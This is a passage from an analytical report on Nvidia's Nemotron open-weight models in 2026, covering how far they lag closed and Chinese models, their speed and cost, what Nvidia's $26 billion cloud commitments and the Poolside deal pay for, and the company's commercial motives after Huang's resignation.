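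Nvidia also announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, an open model that makes quick choices for an agent so that the agent needs less computing. It is a component for agents and does not compete with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia emphasised efficiency in both announcements, as it had with Nemotron 3 Super.

### How many months behind?

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses it to express the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

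On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. The best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had come out two days before and scored 323, which put it 177 days behind the closed frontier. By this measure it was about three months behind the best Chinese open model.

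The lag is smallest on the day a model comes out and grows daily until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at their releases. There is no obvious trend. Closed developers may also have had better unreleased models.

Nvidia was further behind than Amazon. On version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, Ultra scored below GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025 that scored 51. If the order is the same on other measures, Ultra was about a year behind the closed frontier in December 2026. It was also at least about nine months behind the best Chinese open models, since GLM-5 had already scored higher than Ultra by early March. The three-month gap between Amazon and Moonshot is a fair measure of how American open models compare with Chinese ones, but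 it is of little use for judging Nvidia's.

Amazon (2026) reports that its Ergo model ranks first among American open models on all seven coding benchmarks it used, though Amazon's main charts omit Nemotron. Ergo also beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 to 59 on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses. Amazon kept these tasks out of the training data, but Ergo probably still has an advantage on them because Amazon developed it for this kind of work.

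Other estimates of the lag between open and closed models are slightly longer than Raschka's figure for Kimi. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a much longer lag on those with private questions (eight to ten months) than on those with public ones (four to six months).

This fits what happened when Artificial Analysis switched to version 5. One explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily for well-known public tests, so their scores overstate their ability. Another is that the newer private tests involve longer agent tasks, in which closed models really are further ahead. Version 5 changed both how public the tests are and how long the tasks are, so it can't show which explanation is right. If the first is right, Kimi's 93 days may make it look better than it is.

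### Do speed and cost matter more?

Nvidia designed Nemotron for business agents, which don't always need the most capable model. An agent that sorts invoices or answers routine questions doesn't need to solve research-level physics problems. It may call the model dozens of times to finish one job, so a slow model keeps the customer waiting at every step. Once a model does the job reliably, a company gains more from a faster or cheaper model than from a more capable one.

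Lambert expected open models to do best at narrow, repetitive jobs, and predicted in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that success there would attract investment in efficient models for particular fields. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues that open and closed models are both good enough for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. But Mozilla's figures are based on the length of task that a model completes half the time, a failure rate that few businesses would accept.

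There is good evidence that Nvidia's Ultra, like Super, is fast. Artificial Analysis ran Ultra on command-line tasks with limits of 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, and told each model its limit in advance. Ultra finished fastest at every limit, with competitive scores. On the newer index, it takes 4.7 minutes per task, compared with a median of 14.2 minutes for large open models.

Kimi is slow by comparison. Kimi K3 averaged 83 steps and 120,000 output tokens per task in a test of office work, and took about two and a half times as long as Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro produces 77 tokens a second.

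Ultra's speed advantage shrank after launch. The step-limit test used pre-release speeds of more than 400 tokens a second from a single provider. The median across the companies that now offer the model is 181 tokens a second, still more than twice as fast as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The evidence on cost is weaker. Ultra costs $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.30 per million output tokens, slightly above the medians for large open models ($0.51 and $1.84). On the newer index it costs $2.50 per task. There is no figure for a Chinese model on the same version, but the costs from July, on an earlier version, show what Nvidia is up against:

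| Model | Type | Cost per task, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese, open | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | American, closed | $0.21 |
| GLM-5.2 | Chinese, open | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | Chinese, open | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | American, closed | $1.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | American, closed | $2.75 |

The figures for DeepSeek and Opus come from Artificial Analysis (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored four points more than Ultra on version 4.0, and it is by far the cheapest model in this table. A company that cares mainly about cost would probably choose DeepSeek, unless it needs fast answers or cannot use a Chinese model.

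Ultra looks better value next to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which costs roughly four times as much, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If both models used the same number of tokens per attempt, and the company could detect failed attempts and retry them, Ultra would be cheaper whenever it succeeded more than a quarter as often as Kimi. It might easily do that on routine work, but on FrontierCode it succeeds about one twenty-third as often, so each acceptable change would cost nearly six times as much as with Kimi.

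Many businesses can't just retry a failed task, because the failure reaches a customer. In Nvidia's own telecom test, Nemotron 3 Super failed on about 31 more tasks in every hundred than Qwen3.5-122B did. If a company paid someone $5 to sort out each failure, the extra failures would cost it about $153 per hundred calls. Even if Nemotron were free and Qwen cost $0.32 a call, the price of a GLM-5.2 task in July, choosing Nemotron would save the company only $32 in model fees per hundred calls. The two models did equally well in the retail test, so Nemotron's speed would be a good reason to choose it there. Ultra later scored 83% on a telecom test from the same benchmark, much better than Super but still below the 95% scored by a Qwen model less than a quarter of Ultra's size.

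Companies that want a cheap, fast model and don't need the weights can also buy access to a small closed one. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 36 on version 5 of the index, three times Ultra's score.

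## What does the $26 billion pay for?

By December 2026 Nvidia's models were well behind the best Chinese ones. Much of the hope that Nvidia would catch up rested on the $26 billion that WIRED had reported in March. That sum is most likely what Nvidia had agreed to pay cloud companies for computing capacity, some of it for purposes unrelated to open models. But it leaves out the cost of Nvidia's staff, its own computers and a $6 billion deal with the start-up Poolside, so Nvidia could be spending more or less than $26 billion on open models.

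### Where the figure comes from

WIRED attributed the figure to a 2025 filing. This was probably Nvidia's *Form 10-Q*, its report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025. In a note on its commitments, Nvidia lists $26 billion of multi-year agreements to pay cloud providers for computing capacity. Nvidia had therefore contracted to pay this money but had not yet spent it.

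The amount and the year match WIRED's report. The period is also about right, since Nvidia expected to pay most of the money by January 2031 and most early reports of the plan gave five years.

Still, the match is an inference. Nvidia does not mention open models in the note on commitments. It writes that it expects to use the agreements for "our research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is a service that Nvidia uses to rent computing to its customers.

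Going by the wording of Nvidia's filing, open models are at most one of several uses for the rented capacity. The filing is better evidence of what the contracts cover than the executives' confirmation to WIRED, because a company can face penalties for misleading investors in a filing. It is also unclear whether the executives meant that all the capacity was for open models or only that Nvidia was investing heavily in them.

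Nvidia seems to have signed many of the agreements shortly before the October filing. The reported total for cloud services in July 2025 was $12.6 billion. Nvidia's note on commitments for that quarter doesn't list cloud services separately, but its payment schedule is consistent with this total. In July, Nvidia's total commitments for the years after January 2026 were $14.8 billion. In October, cloud services alone came to $25 billion for the same years, so Nvidia must have added at least $10 billion of cloud payments in three months.

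### Why Nvidia may be spending less on open models

Besides language models, Nvidia's research covers chips, networking equipment, and software for cars and robots. Any of this work could use rented computing, and Nvidia does not say how it divides the capacity.

Not all of NVIDIA's open models are language models. In its fiscal 2026 results, NVIDIA highlighted Earth-2, a family of open weather-forecasting models. Earth-2 may be valuable to meteorologists, but a company can't use it in place of Qwen or DeepSeek.

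The language models that Nvidia has released also seem too cheap to account for the $26 billion. Three weeks on a thousand chips is enough to pretrain Nemotron 3 Super. That is roughly 500,000 chip-hours, which would cost $5 million at a deliberately high price of $10 per chip-hour. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses about 4.6 times as many parameters for each token, so pretraining it on the same amount of text would cost about $23 million.

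The full cost of developing these models was certainly much higher, because Nvidia also had to pay for failed experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training examples with other models. But it expected to pay cloud companies $6 billion in fiscal 2027 alone. Even at $500 million per leading model, which is within Bengio and colleagues' range, that would pay for twelve models. Either Nvidia is planning much larger models than it has published, or it uses most of the capacity for something else.

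Nvidia may also pay less than the full $26 billion. It notes that cloud companies may reduce or end some of the capacity, or sell it to other customers, which would reduce what Nvidia owes. Other customers were easy to find at the time. When Nvidia announced its results that November, Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (NVIDIA (2025)).

The right to sell the capacity to someone else suggests that some of these agreements work partly as guarantees. A small cloud company can borrow money for Nvidia chips more easily if Nvidia has promised to rent them if nobody else does. Nvidia does not describe the agreements this way, but it has supported its partners in similar ways. The October 2025 filing also shows that Nvidia guaranteed up to $860 million of lease payments for a partner setting up a data centre. By July 2026 it had promised much larger sums, including up to $105 billion of credit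 support connected with an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. If some of the cloud agreements serve the same purpose, that part of the $26 billion is closer to a sales expense than a research budget.

### Why Nvidia may be spending more

The people who build the models are a separate cost from the cloud agreements. More than 500 people were working on Nemotron in early 2026. If each cost Nvidia $1 million a year in salary and shares, the team would cost $2.5 billion over five years.

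Most of Nvidia's research spending falls outside the agreements. Nvidia spent $13 billion on research and development in the first nine months of its fiscal year 2026, which ended in January 2026. The full-year total was about $18.5 billion if research made up the same share of operating expenses in the fourth quarter as in the third. The $6 billion of cloud payments due the following year equals about a third of that total. The rest could pay for a great deal of work on models, although chip design presumably takes most of it.

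Nvidia also has its own computers and is preparing to add many more. Its report for the quarter to 26 April 2026 lists $32.4 billion of future payments on leases that have not yet begun, up from $7.1 billion in July 2025. The leases are mainly for data centres to support research and development, and run for 3 to 20 years. By April 2026, Nvidia had promised more for these leases than for cloud services. The $26 billion does not include these lease payments.

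A dollar also buys more computing in Nvidia's own data centres than in someone else's. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs, so hardware that it sells for $4 million costs it roughly $1 million to make. A cloud company has to pay the full price and recover it through the rent it charges. Nvidia's real saving is smaller while chips are scarce, because it gives up a sale for each chip it keeps. But its accounts record only the production cost, so its spending on computing looks smaller than a competitor's would for the same work.

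Nvidia does not publish a budget for open models, so there is no way to total these items without the unrelated research. The $26 billion is good evidence that Nvidia has access to a lot of computing power, but it is almost useless as an estimate of what the company will spend on competing with DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### What later filings show

Nvidia's cloud commitments barely changed after March 2026. GfxSpeak reports that they stood at $30 billion in April and $29 billion in July. If the $26 billion had been the start of a growing programme of open models, the commitments might have risen quickly over those months.

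The table shows how much Nvidia expected to pay in each fiscal year, in billions of dollars. Each fiscal year ends in January of the year it is named after.

| Fiscal year | As of October 2025 | As of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 (last quarter only) | – |
| 2027 | 6 | 6 (last three quarters only) |
| 2028 | 6 | 7 |
| 2029 | 5 | 7 |
| 2030 | 4 | 5 |
| 2031 | 4 (includes later years) | 3 |
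| 2032 and later | – | 2 |
| **Total** | **26** | **30** |

These totals fall as Nvidia pays its bills and rise as it signs new agreements. Since $1 billion of the original sum was due by January 2026, Nvidia must have added at least $5 billion in new commitments by April. Between April and July, it probably signed new agreements worth less than it paid.

Nvidia's other commitments grew much faster. Its commitments for manufacturing, supplies and production capacity rose from $50 billion in October 2025 to $119 billion in April and $279 billion in July. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports commitments of $390 billion for October 2026 and a total of $540 billion to suppliers and customers. Neither figure shows how much was for cloud services.

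Nvidia also changed the stated purpose of the cloud agreements in April, writing that it would use them "primarily" for research and development and no longer mentioning DGX Cloud. This removes one reason to think the figure overstates Nvidia's spending on its own models. But it does not show that the research is about open models, and Nvidia may have just needed less capacity for DGX Cloud.

Nvidia's cloud commitments were flat, but its data-centre leases grew, which suggests that it was moving research onto computers it controls rather than losing interest in models. About four fifths of its operating expenses went on research in late 2025, and those expenses rose by 57% in the year to October 2026, to $9.2 billion a quarter (NVIDIA).

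Nvidia could pay for a much larger open-model programme. In the three months to October 2026 it returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders through dividends and share purchases, more than the entire $26 billion. In the first quarter of fiscal 2027 it invested $18.6 billion in private companies, including some AI model developers, and infrastructure funds. In November 2025 it also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which develops closed models.

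All these figures come from Nvidia's own accounts, which the SEC has begun to examine. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* relays November 2026 reports that the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. The Wall Street Journal could not determine exactly what the inquiry is focused on, so there is no particular reason yet to doubt the cloud figures.

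The inquiry came after Nvidia's chief executive resigned. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, was temporarily running the company when it published its results in November. Nvidia has promised to pay the cloud companies but has not promised anyone a model, so a new chief executive could use the rented computers for chip design or robotics instead of language models without breaking any of the cloud agreements.

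### The Poolside deal

Nvidia's clearest spending on open models came in August 2026, when it agreed to pay $6 billion to license technology from Poolside, a start-up that had spent three and a half years building AI models that write software. Nvidia also hired 109 Poolside employees to work on Nemotron and invested $1 billion in the remaining company. The investment valued Poolside at $12 billion before the new money, which should give Nvidia a stake of about 8%.

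The licence covers Poolside's "model factory", the software it used to build its models. It is not exclusive, so Poolside can keep using the technology and license it to others. Poolside's three founders are staying. TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* quotes a letter in which the company told its investors that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (a purchase made mainly to get a company's staff).

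The published terms come from Poolside's letter, and Poolside had an obvious interest in presenting the deal this way. The news site PYMNTS reported in *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* that neither company immediately replied to its questions. But Nvidia had used the same structure before. In December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, which makes chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's founder and other staff, in a deal TNW puts at $20 billion. Nvidia said then, too, that it had not acquired the company.

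The Poolside licence fee alone equals the $6 billion that Nvidia had expected to pay cloud companies in all of fiscal 2027. The deal is a separate expense, so it is the best evidence that Nvidia's spending is not capped at $26 billion. It is also much more clearly connected to open models than the cloud agreements are, because the new staff were joining the Nemotron team.

None of Nvidia's $6 billion licence fee to Poolside will pay for Nemotron training runs, because Poolside plans to pass the money to its investors by the end of 2027. Nvidia gets some software and a group of experienced engineers, who would make the Nemotron team of early 2026 about a fifth larger. The fee comes to $55 million for each of the 109 people who moved. That is an extraordinary price even if the software is very good, and it is better evidence of how much Nvidia wanted the team than of how much its models will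 improve.

Poolside agreed to the deal after failing to secure enough computing power. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal, reports that Poolside had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 GPUs. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. This supports Lambert's argument that few companies can afford to keep building competitive open models. By comparison, $2 billion was about four months of the cloud payments Nvidia had planned for fiscal 2027.

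Nvidia, by contrast, already had plenty of computing power when it released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, yet the model scored below Kimi K2.6. Nvidia then paid so much for engineers and software, which suggests it thought Nemotron was held back mainly by a shortage of expertise rather than chips. Nemotron 4 Super is the first model the new staff could have influenced much, but they joined so late in its development that their effect may only become clear in later models.

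## Why would a chipmaker give its models away?

Nvidia can afford to give its models away because it makes its money from chips, which people need to run free models. The models cost little compared with Nvidia's sales, so it has a sound commercial reason to keep publishing them. But Nvidia earns just as much when a customer runs a Chinese model on its chips, so it has much less reason to try to beat DeepSeek or Alibaba.

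### More customers for chips

When a business uses Claude or GPT through the model owner's service, the owner and its cloud suppliers choose the chips. A business that runs an open model on its own servers has to buy the hardware itself, and usually chooses Nvidia. In August 2025, Huang told analysts that open models had "fueled the adoption of AI in enterprises" because businesses wanted to build their own software on them, according to CIO Dive.

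Lambert (2026) argues in *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* that Nvidia wants many companies to be able to build models, so that a few do not monopolise AI. This would explain why Nvidia publishes training data and code as well as weights. A company with the data and code can train a new model, which takes far more chips than fine-tuning an existing one.

Nvidia probably favours open models because it wants to depend less on its largest customers. A wish to sell more chips does not explain this preference by itself, since closed models run on Nvidia chips too. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress reported $49 billion of quarterly data-centre sales to the biggest cloud and internet companies and $40 billion to everyone else. Sales to the second group, which includes smaller cloud companies, ordinary businesses and governments, had grown by 138% in a year. Kress described customers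 outside the big cloud companies as having "no interest in designing their own custom silicon".

But Vivek Arya, an analyst on the call, pointed out that two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were designing chips, and that OpenAI had just claimed that its own chip, Jalapeño, was better than Nvidia's Blackwell. If a handful of companies ended up running most of the world's AI, they could replace Nvidia's chips with their own or bargain down the price. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) gives this risk as Nvidia's financial reason for supporting open models.

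There is little evidence that Nemotron itself brings in buyers. Kress announced on the August call that Amazon's cloud division would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs and also offer Nemotron to its customers. A free model probably had little to do with an order of that size.

### Testing its own systems

Briski told WIRED that building models also tests Nvidia's own systems. Catanzaro similarly told Lambert in their interview that Nemotron is meant both for research on Nvidia's systems and to support outside developers. Nvidia was doing that research long before anyone called the company a counterweight to China. Its foundational work between 2019 and 2022 included Megatron-LM, software for splitting one large model across many chips.

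Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Super mostly in NVFP4, its 4-bit format. This tested the format in a long and expensive training run and showed customers that they could use it too. DIGITIMES reports that the models also help guide Nvidia's plans for future hardware. That makes sense, because engineers who have watched a training run slow down know what to improve in the next chip.

This motive would remain even if nobody downloaded Nemotron. But it explains only why Nvidia builds models, not why it releases them, since the company could run the same tests and keep the weights to itself. It also gives Nvidia no reason to match the leading Chinese models, because a model that scores well below Kimi strains a network of chips as much as one that scores above it.

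### Keeping developers on Nvidia hardware

DIGITIMES also describes Nvidia's releases as a way to build a community of developers tied to its hardware. A developer who starts with the 4-bit version of Nemotron and Nvidia's software will have to redo some work to move to another company's chips. The tie is fairly loose, though, because Nvidia's licence lets anyone modify the model, and a rival chipmaker could adapt it and publish the result.

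Nvidia uses other companies' open models in the same way. A post on its blog, *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026), promotes the company's laptops and desktops as a way to run open models privately. Customers can now link up to eight DGX Spark computers to run large models such as Meta's Muse Spark Open. The post lists Nemotron 4 Super alongside new models from Meta and Thinking Machines, an American start-up.

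On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, which mainly distributes other people's models, for $12.9 billion (Kyal, 2026, *Nvidia postQ*). That is about half of the $26 billion. Bamboo Works' *China gains ground in open AI race* explains that Nvidia would learn earlier which models developers were adopting and could draw more of their work towards its own software and chips.

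Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and not to require its users to adopt Nvidia chips. It has a good commercial reason to keep that promise, because the site is valuable only as long as almost everyone publishes there. Alibaba and DeepSeek do too, so the purchase would make Nvidia the owner of the main site where the rest of the world downloads Chinese models.

### Insurance against Huawei

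Nvidia warns investors in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if people deploy it on competitors' platforms.

DeepSeek had given Nvidia cause to worry. Developers usually let chipmakers test a major model before its release, so it runs well from the first day. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek gave Huawei a preliminary version of V4 several weeks ahead but had not yet given one to Nvidia or its American rival AMD. Counterpoint Research calls V4 China's clearest test of whether it can make progress in AI without Nvidia.

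Nemotron partly protects Nvidia against this, because whatever DeepSeek does, at least one large open model will run best on Nvidia's chips. But the protection depends on the model's quality. A customer who wants DeepSeek V4 for difficult programming work won't accept Nemotron 3 Ultra instead just because it runs faster.

Nvidia can protect itself more cheaply by making DeepSeek's models run well on Nvidia chips. It can do this without DeepSeek's help once the weights are public, though the work may be finished a few weeks late.

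### Lambert's two scenarios

In August 2026 Lambert described two ways Nvidia's bet could end. In the first, companies use Nvidia's data and code to train their own models, and the resulting chip sales earn Nvidia more than Nemotron cost. Lambert thinks this has to happen within a few years, unless another open-model company finds a way to make money from openness. The returns would also have to keep pace with what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from selling access, because the cost of competing with them keeps rising.

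In the second scenario, nobody finds a way to fund open models at the frontier, and open models diverge from closed ones. They become cheap, specialised and easy to modify, and do the repetitive jobs Lambert predicted for them in March, often with private data on a company's own servers. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the most valuable markets, such as software engineering and drug discovery.

Lambert considers the second scenario more likely. Training has become more complex, so fewer companies want to do all of it themselves and more fine-tune a finished model. Fewer developers now publish base models, and some are experimenting with licences that give them a share of their users' revenue.

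The second scenario would not be bad for Nvidia's business, since companies need chips to fine-tune models and run their agents. It would do more harm to Nemotron's chances as a counterweight. Nemotron's clearest advantage over its Chinese competitors is that Nvidia publishes most of the training recipe, and companies that only fine-tune have little use for it. Lambert names three models that such companies choose: Inkling Small and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.

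### How much would Nvidia have to sell?

A rough calculation shows how little Nvidia needs for the first scenario to come true. Suppose Nvidia spends the whole $26 billion on open models, evenly over five years. In fiscal 2026 it had revenue of $215.9 billion and a gross margin of 71.1%, so each extra $100 of sales left it with about $71 after production costs.

- **Annual cost:** $26 billion ÷ 5 = $5.2 billion
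- **Extra annual sales needed:** $5.2 billion ÷ 0.711 = about $7.3 billion
- **Share of fiscal 2026 revenue:** $7.3 billion ÷ $215.9 billion = about 3.4%

Nvidia has grown quickly. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in $7.3 billion in less than six days.

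The calculation ignores tax, interest and the cost of winning the extra sales. It also assumes that Nvidia's margin stays the same and that the sales start at once. The $26 billion itself is a doubtful figure for open models, since Nvidia can use the cloud capacity for other research. Changing these assumptions one at a time makes a moderate difference:

| Case | Extra annual sales needed | Share of fiscal 2026 revenue |
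|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $7.3 billion | 3.4% |
| Only half of the $26 billion goes to open models | $3.7 billion | 1.7% |
| Gross margin of 75%, as in the quarter to July 2026 | $6.9 billion | 3.2% |
| Poolside's $6 billion licence fee added to the cost | $9.0 billion | 4.2% |
| Extra sales only in the last three of the five years | $12.2 billion | 5.6% |

The last row matters because Nvidia can't currently make enough chips. Kress told analysts in August that customers' forecasts implied sales would double in the next fiscal year, but that Nvidia could supply growth of only about 70%. She expected the shortage to last at least until January 2028. Until then, a new customer who wants chips for Nemotron will mostly get ones that would otherwise have gone to another customer. Extra demand might let Nvidia charge more, but it wouldn't let Nvidia sell many more chips.

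Knowing which sales to count is much harder. If a bank buys Nvidia chips to run Nemotron but would otherwise have bought the same chips to run Qwen, Nvidia has earned nothing from the model. If only one dollar in ten of the chip sales connected with Nemotron is additional, Nvidia would need $73 billion of connected sales a year to break even, about a third of its fiscal 2026 revenue. Nobody outside Nvidia can measure this proportion, and Nvidia may not be able to either.

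So the programme is cheap for Nvidia and could easily pay for itself, but it would be difficult to prove that it had. Nvidia could also end the programme with little effect on its profits.

### Support for Chinese models

Nvidia's conduct in the summer of 2026 showed that it cares little which models its customers run. In July, Huang told Axios' Mike Allen that the Chinese models were "excellent" and that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning Washington about the risks of those models. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one OpenAI executive spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. Later that week, Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter in favour of open weights (Lichtenberg,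 *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post to warn*, 2026).

In August Nvidia followed this up with engineering work. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *卖铲者or两面人？* (2026) ("Shovel seller or two-faced?") summarises a CNBC report on what Nvidia called a local AI initiative. Nvidia said it would optimise its hardware for leading open models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, Google's models and its own. It promised that a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 would run well on its RTX graphics cards from the day of release. A software update also made it easier to link several DGX Sparks, which is necessary to run V4 Flash or Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

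OECD's *Nvidia Expands Support for Chinese AI Models Amid U.S. Regulatory Risks* (2026) notes that Nvidia supported these models despite its own warnings that Washington might restrict such support. According to Huxiu, an Nvidia employee defended the work by arguing that supporting models from around the world strengthens American technology's position.

That defence is reasonable if the aim is to stop Huawei. Nvidia has most reason to fear Chinese models running on Huawei chips, and every improvement in how Qwen runs on Nvidia hardware makes that outcome less likely. But the same work helps a model Nvidia is supposed to offset, because it makes Qwen more attractive to Western developers choosing between Qwen and Nemotron.

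When another analyst, Timothy Arcuri, asked on the August call whether the rise of open models was good or bad for Nvidia, Huang said he was "delighted by any model succeeding". Kress had already listed Qwen, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and MiniMax among the leading open models that run on Nvidia's chips.

### Sales to China

Nvidia also wants to sell chips to the companies that make these models. According to The National (2026), Huang spent more than a year lobbying Washington to relax export controls so that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older data-centre chip, in China. By May 2026 the US government had approved about ten Chinese buyers. Counterpoint Research names Alibaba and ByteDance among them.

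So far, Nvidia has earned little from this. Chinese customers accounted for less than 1% of its $89 billion of data-centre sales in the quarter to July 2026, and it left China out of its forecast for these sales. The potential losses are easier to see. When the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip, in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Sales under the licences it later received brought in only about $60 million.

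If the lobbying succeeds, Alibaba could use Nvidia's chips to train the next version of Qwen. Nvidia's support for that makes more sense if its main aim is to sell chips than if it is to keep Western developers away from Chinese models, especially if it believes that Alibaba would otherwise buy from Huawei.

### Competing with its own customers

Nvidia has a larger financial interest in closed models than in Nemotron. By August 2026 it had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI developers, almost twice the $26 billion. It expected the developers it supports with its money or credit to make up about a quarter of its business the following year.

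A free model that took many customers from OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore reduce both Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its shares in those companies. If these developers accounted for a quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue, or $54 billion, and bought 14% fewer chips, Nvidia would lose the $7.3 billion that it needed to gain from Nemotron.

This is not a serious danger during the shortage, because Nvidia can sell other customers any chips that OpenAI doesn't buy. It would matter more once supply catches up.

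On the August call, Huang advised businesses to rent intelligence wherever they can, and said he encourages Nvidia's own employees to use cloud services. He said open models are for the specialised AI that a company needs to build and own itself. There is no evidence that Nvidia has held Nemotron back to protect its investments, and the model's weaker scores have simpler explanations. But Nvidia has no obvious reason to make Nemotron as capable as the best closed models.

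### "An expensive shell"

The harshest criticism of Nvidia's motives came from Chinese state media. In August 2026, after the Poolside deal, the Global Times editorial *Nvidia wants to 'copy China's homework' and we welcome it* (2026) warned that if Nvidia treated open source merely as a marketing tool to generate chip orders, the "American DeepSeek" might turn out to be "nothing more than an expensive shell". It argued that a healthy open-source community needs many participants and low barriers to entry, rather than money from one giant company.

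The newspaper has an obvious interest in presenting China's openness as sincere and America's as commercial. It also describes the $6 billion as the cost of building a model, although that sum was Poolside's licence fee. The criticism itself is also weak. Alibaba publishes Qwen partly to sell cloud services, so Qwen would be a shell by the same standard. Other developers need data and training methods to take part, and Nvidia publishes far more of its own than DeepSeek or Alibaba does.

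In *What comes next with open models*, Lambert attributed most open releases to idealistic motives. A commercial motive may also last longer than those. Donors can lose interest in a non-profit developer such as Ai2, and a company that publishes models on principle may stop when money is short. Nvidia can keep releasing open models for as long as it believes that they help sell its chips.

But a commercial motive lasts only as long as the business case does. Meta had a commercial motive for opening Llama and still became more cautious about openness. In *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026), also in the Global Times, Chen Jing of a Chinese research institute similarly describes Nvidia's support for open models as a defensive move that could lose priority once Chinese competition eases.

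That prediction is doubtful. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best models, Nvidia's smaller customers would have fewer good open models to run and be more likely to rent from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia would then have more reason to supply its own model. A more plausible threat to Nemotron is that Chinese or other American developers keep publishing models that run well on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia can get the extra sales without paying for Nemotron.

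### Nvidia without Huang

Huang resigned as chief executive and left the board on 12 November 2026, with immediate effect. Daily Pioneer's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* notes that the company gave no reason. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reports that four days earlier the board had said it would investigate his relationship with a technology executive whom US officials reportedly believed to be a Chinese spy. *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO* (Revell, 2026) also links the resignation to reported extramarital affairs. None of these accounts connects the resignation with open models.

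Kress became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one. In the company's announcement, she promised to "continue advancing the work that has made NVIDIA a leader" in computing and AI, and the new chair, Harvey Jones, said he expected no interruption to Nvidia's product plans (NVIDIA). Neither mentioned open models. Five days later, Kress told analysts it was "business as usual" and raised the growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%.

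Two days after the resignation, Lambert wrote that Nvidia had the same financial interest in open models as before, but that the models had been one of Huang's more ambitious personal bets and their funding would "very likely dry up". He expected Nvidia to concentrate on stability and on delivering its chips. He also thought Huang had been willing to use his influence to protect open models from regulation, and saw no obvious replacement.

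Talent may be a bigger problem than money. Lambert agrees with Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that the United States lacks a leading open model mainly because its most talented researchers work at a few companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers like to work for the leader of a movement, and Huang had helped to attract them. If this is right, Nemotron could suffer even with its budget intact.

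Nvidia has kept announcing open models since then. At its Washington conference in early December, it presented Nemotron 4 Super and urged customers to "own your own intelligence" (Martindale, 2026, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*). Kress therefore did not cancel the programme at once, but the announcement is weak evidence of future funding, because Nvidia must have begun work on the model well before Huang left.

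Washington has also put pressure on Nvidia. On 22 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that officials wanted to know who at Nvidia had overseen compliance with the export rules for China, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). This pressure could make it harder for the company to keep supporting Qwen and DeepSeek so openly, and could make Nemotron more useful as evidence that Nvidia is on America's side. Delgado's post from the Washington conference was about giving "America" access to open models, whereas Catanzaro had spoken in March of an ecosystem that was strong everywhere, but one post is not much evidence of a new strategy.

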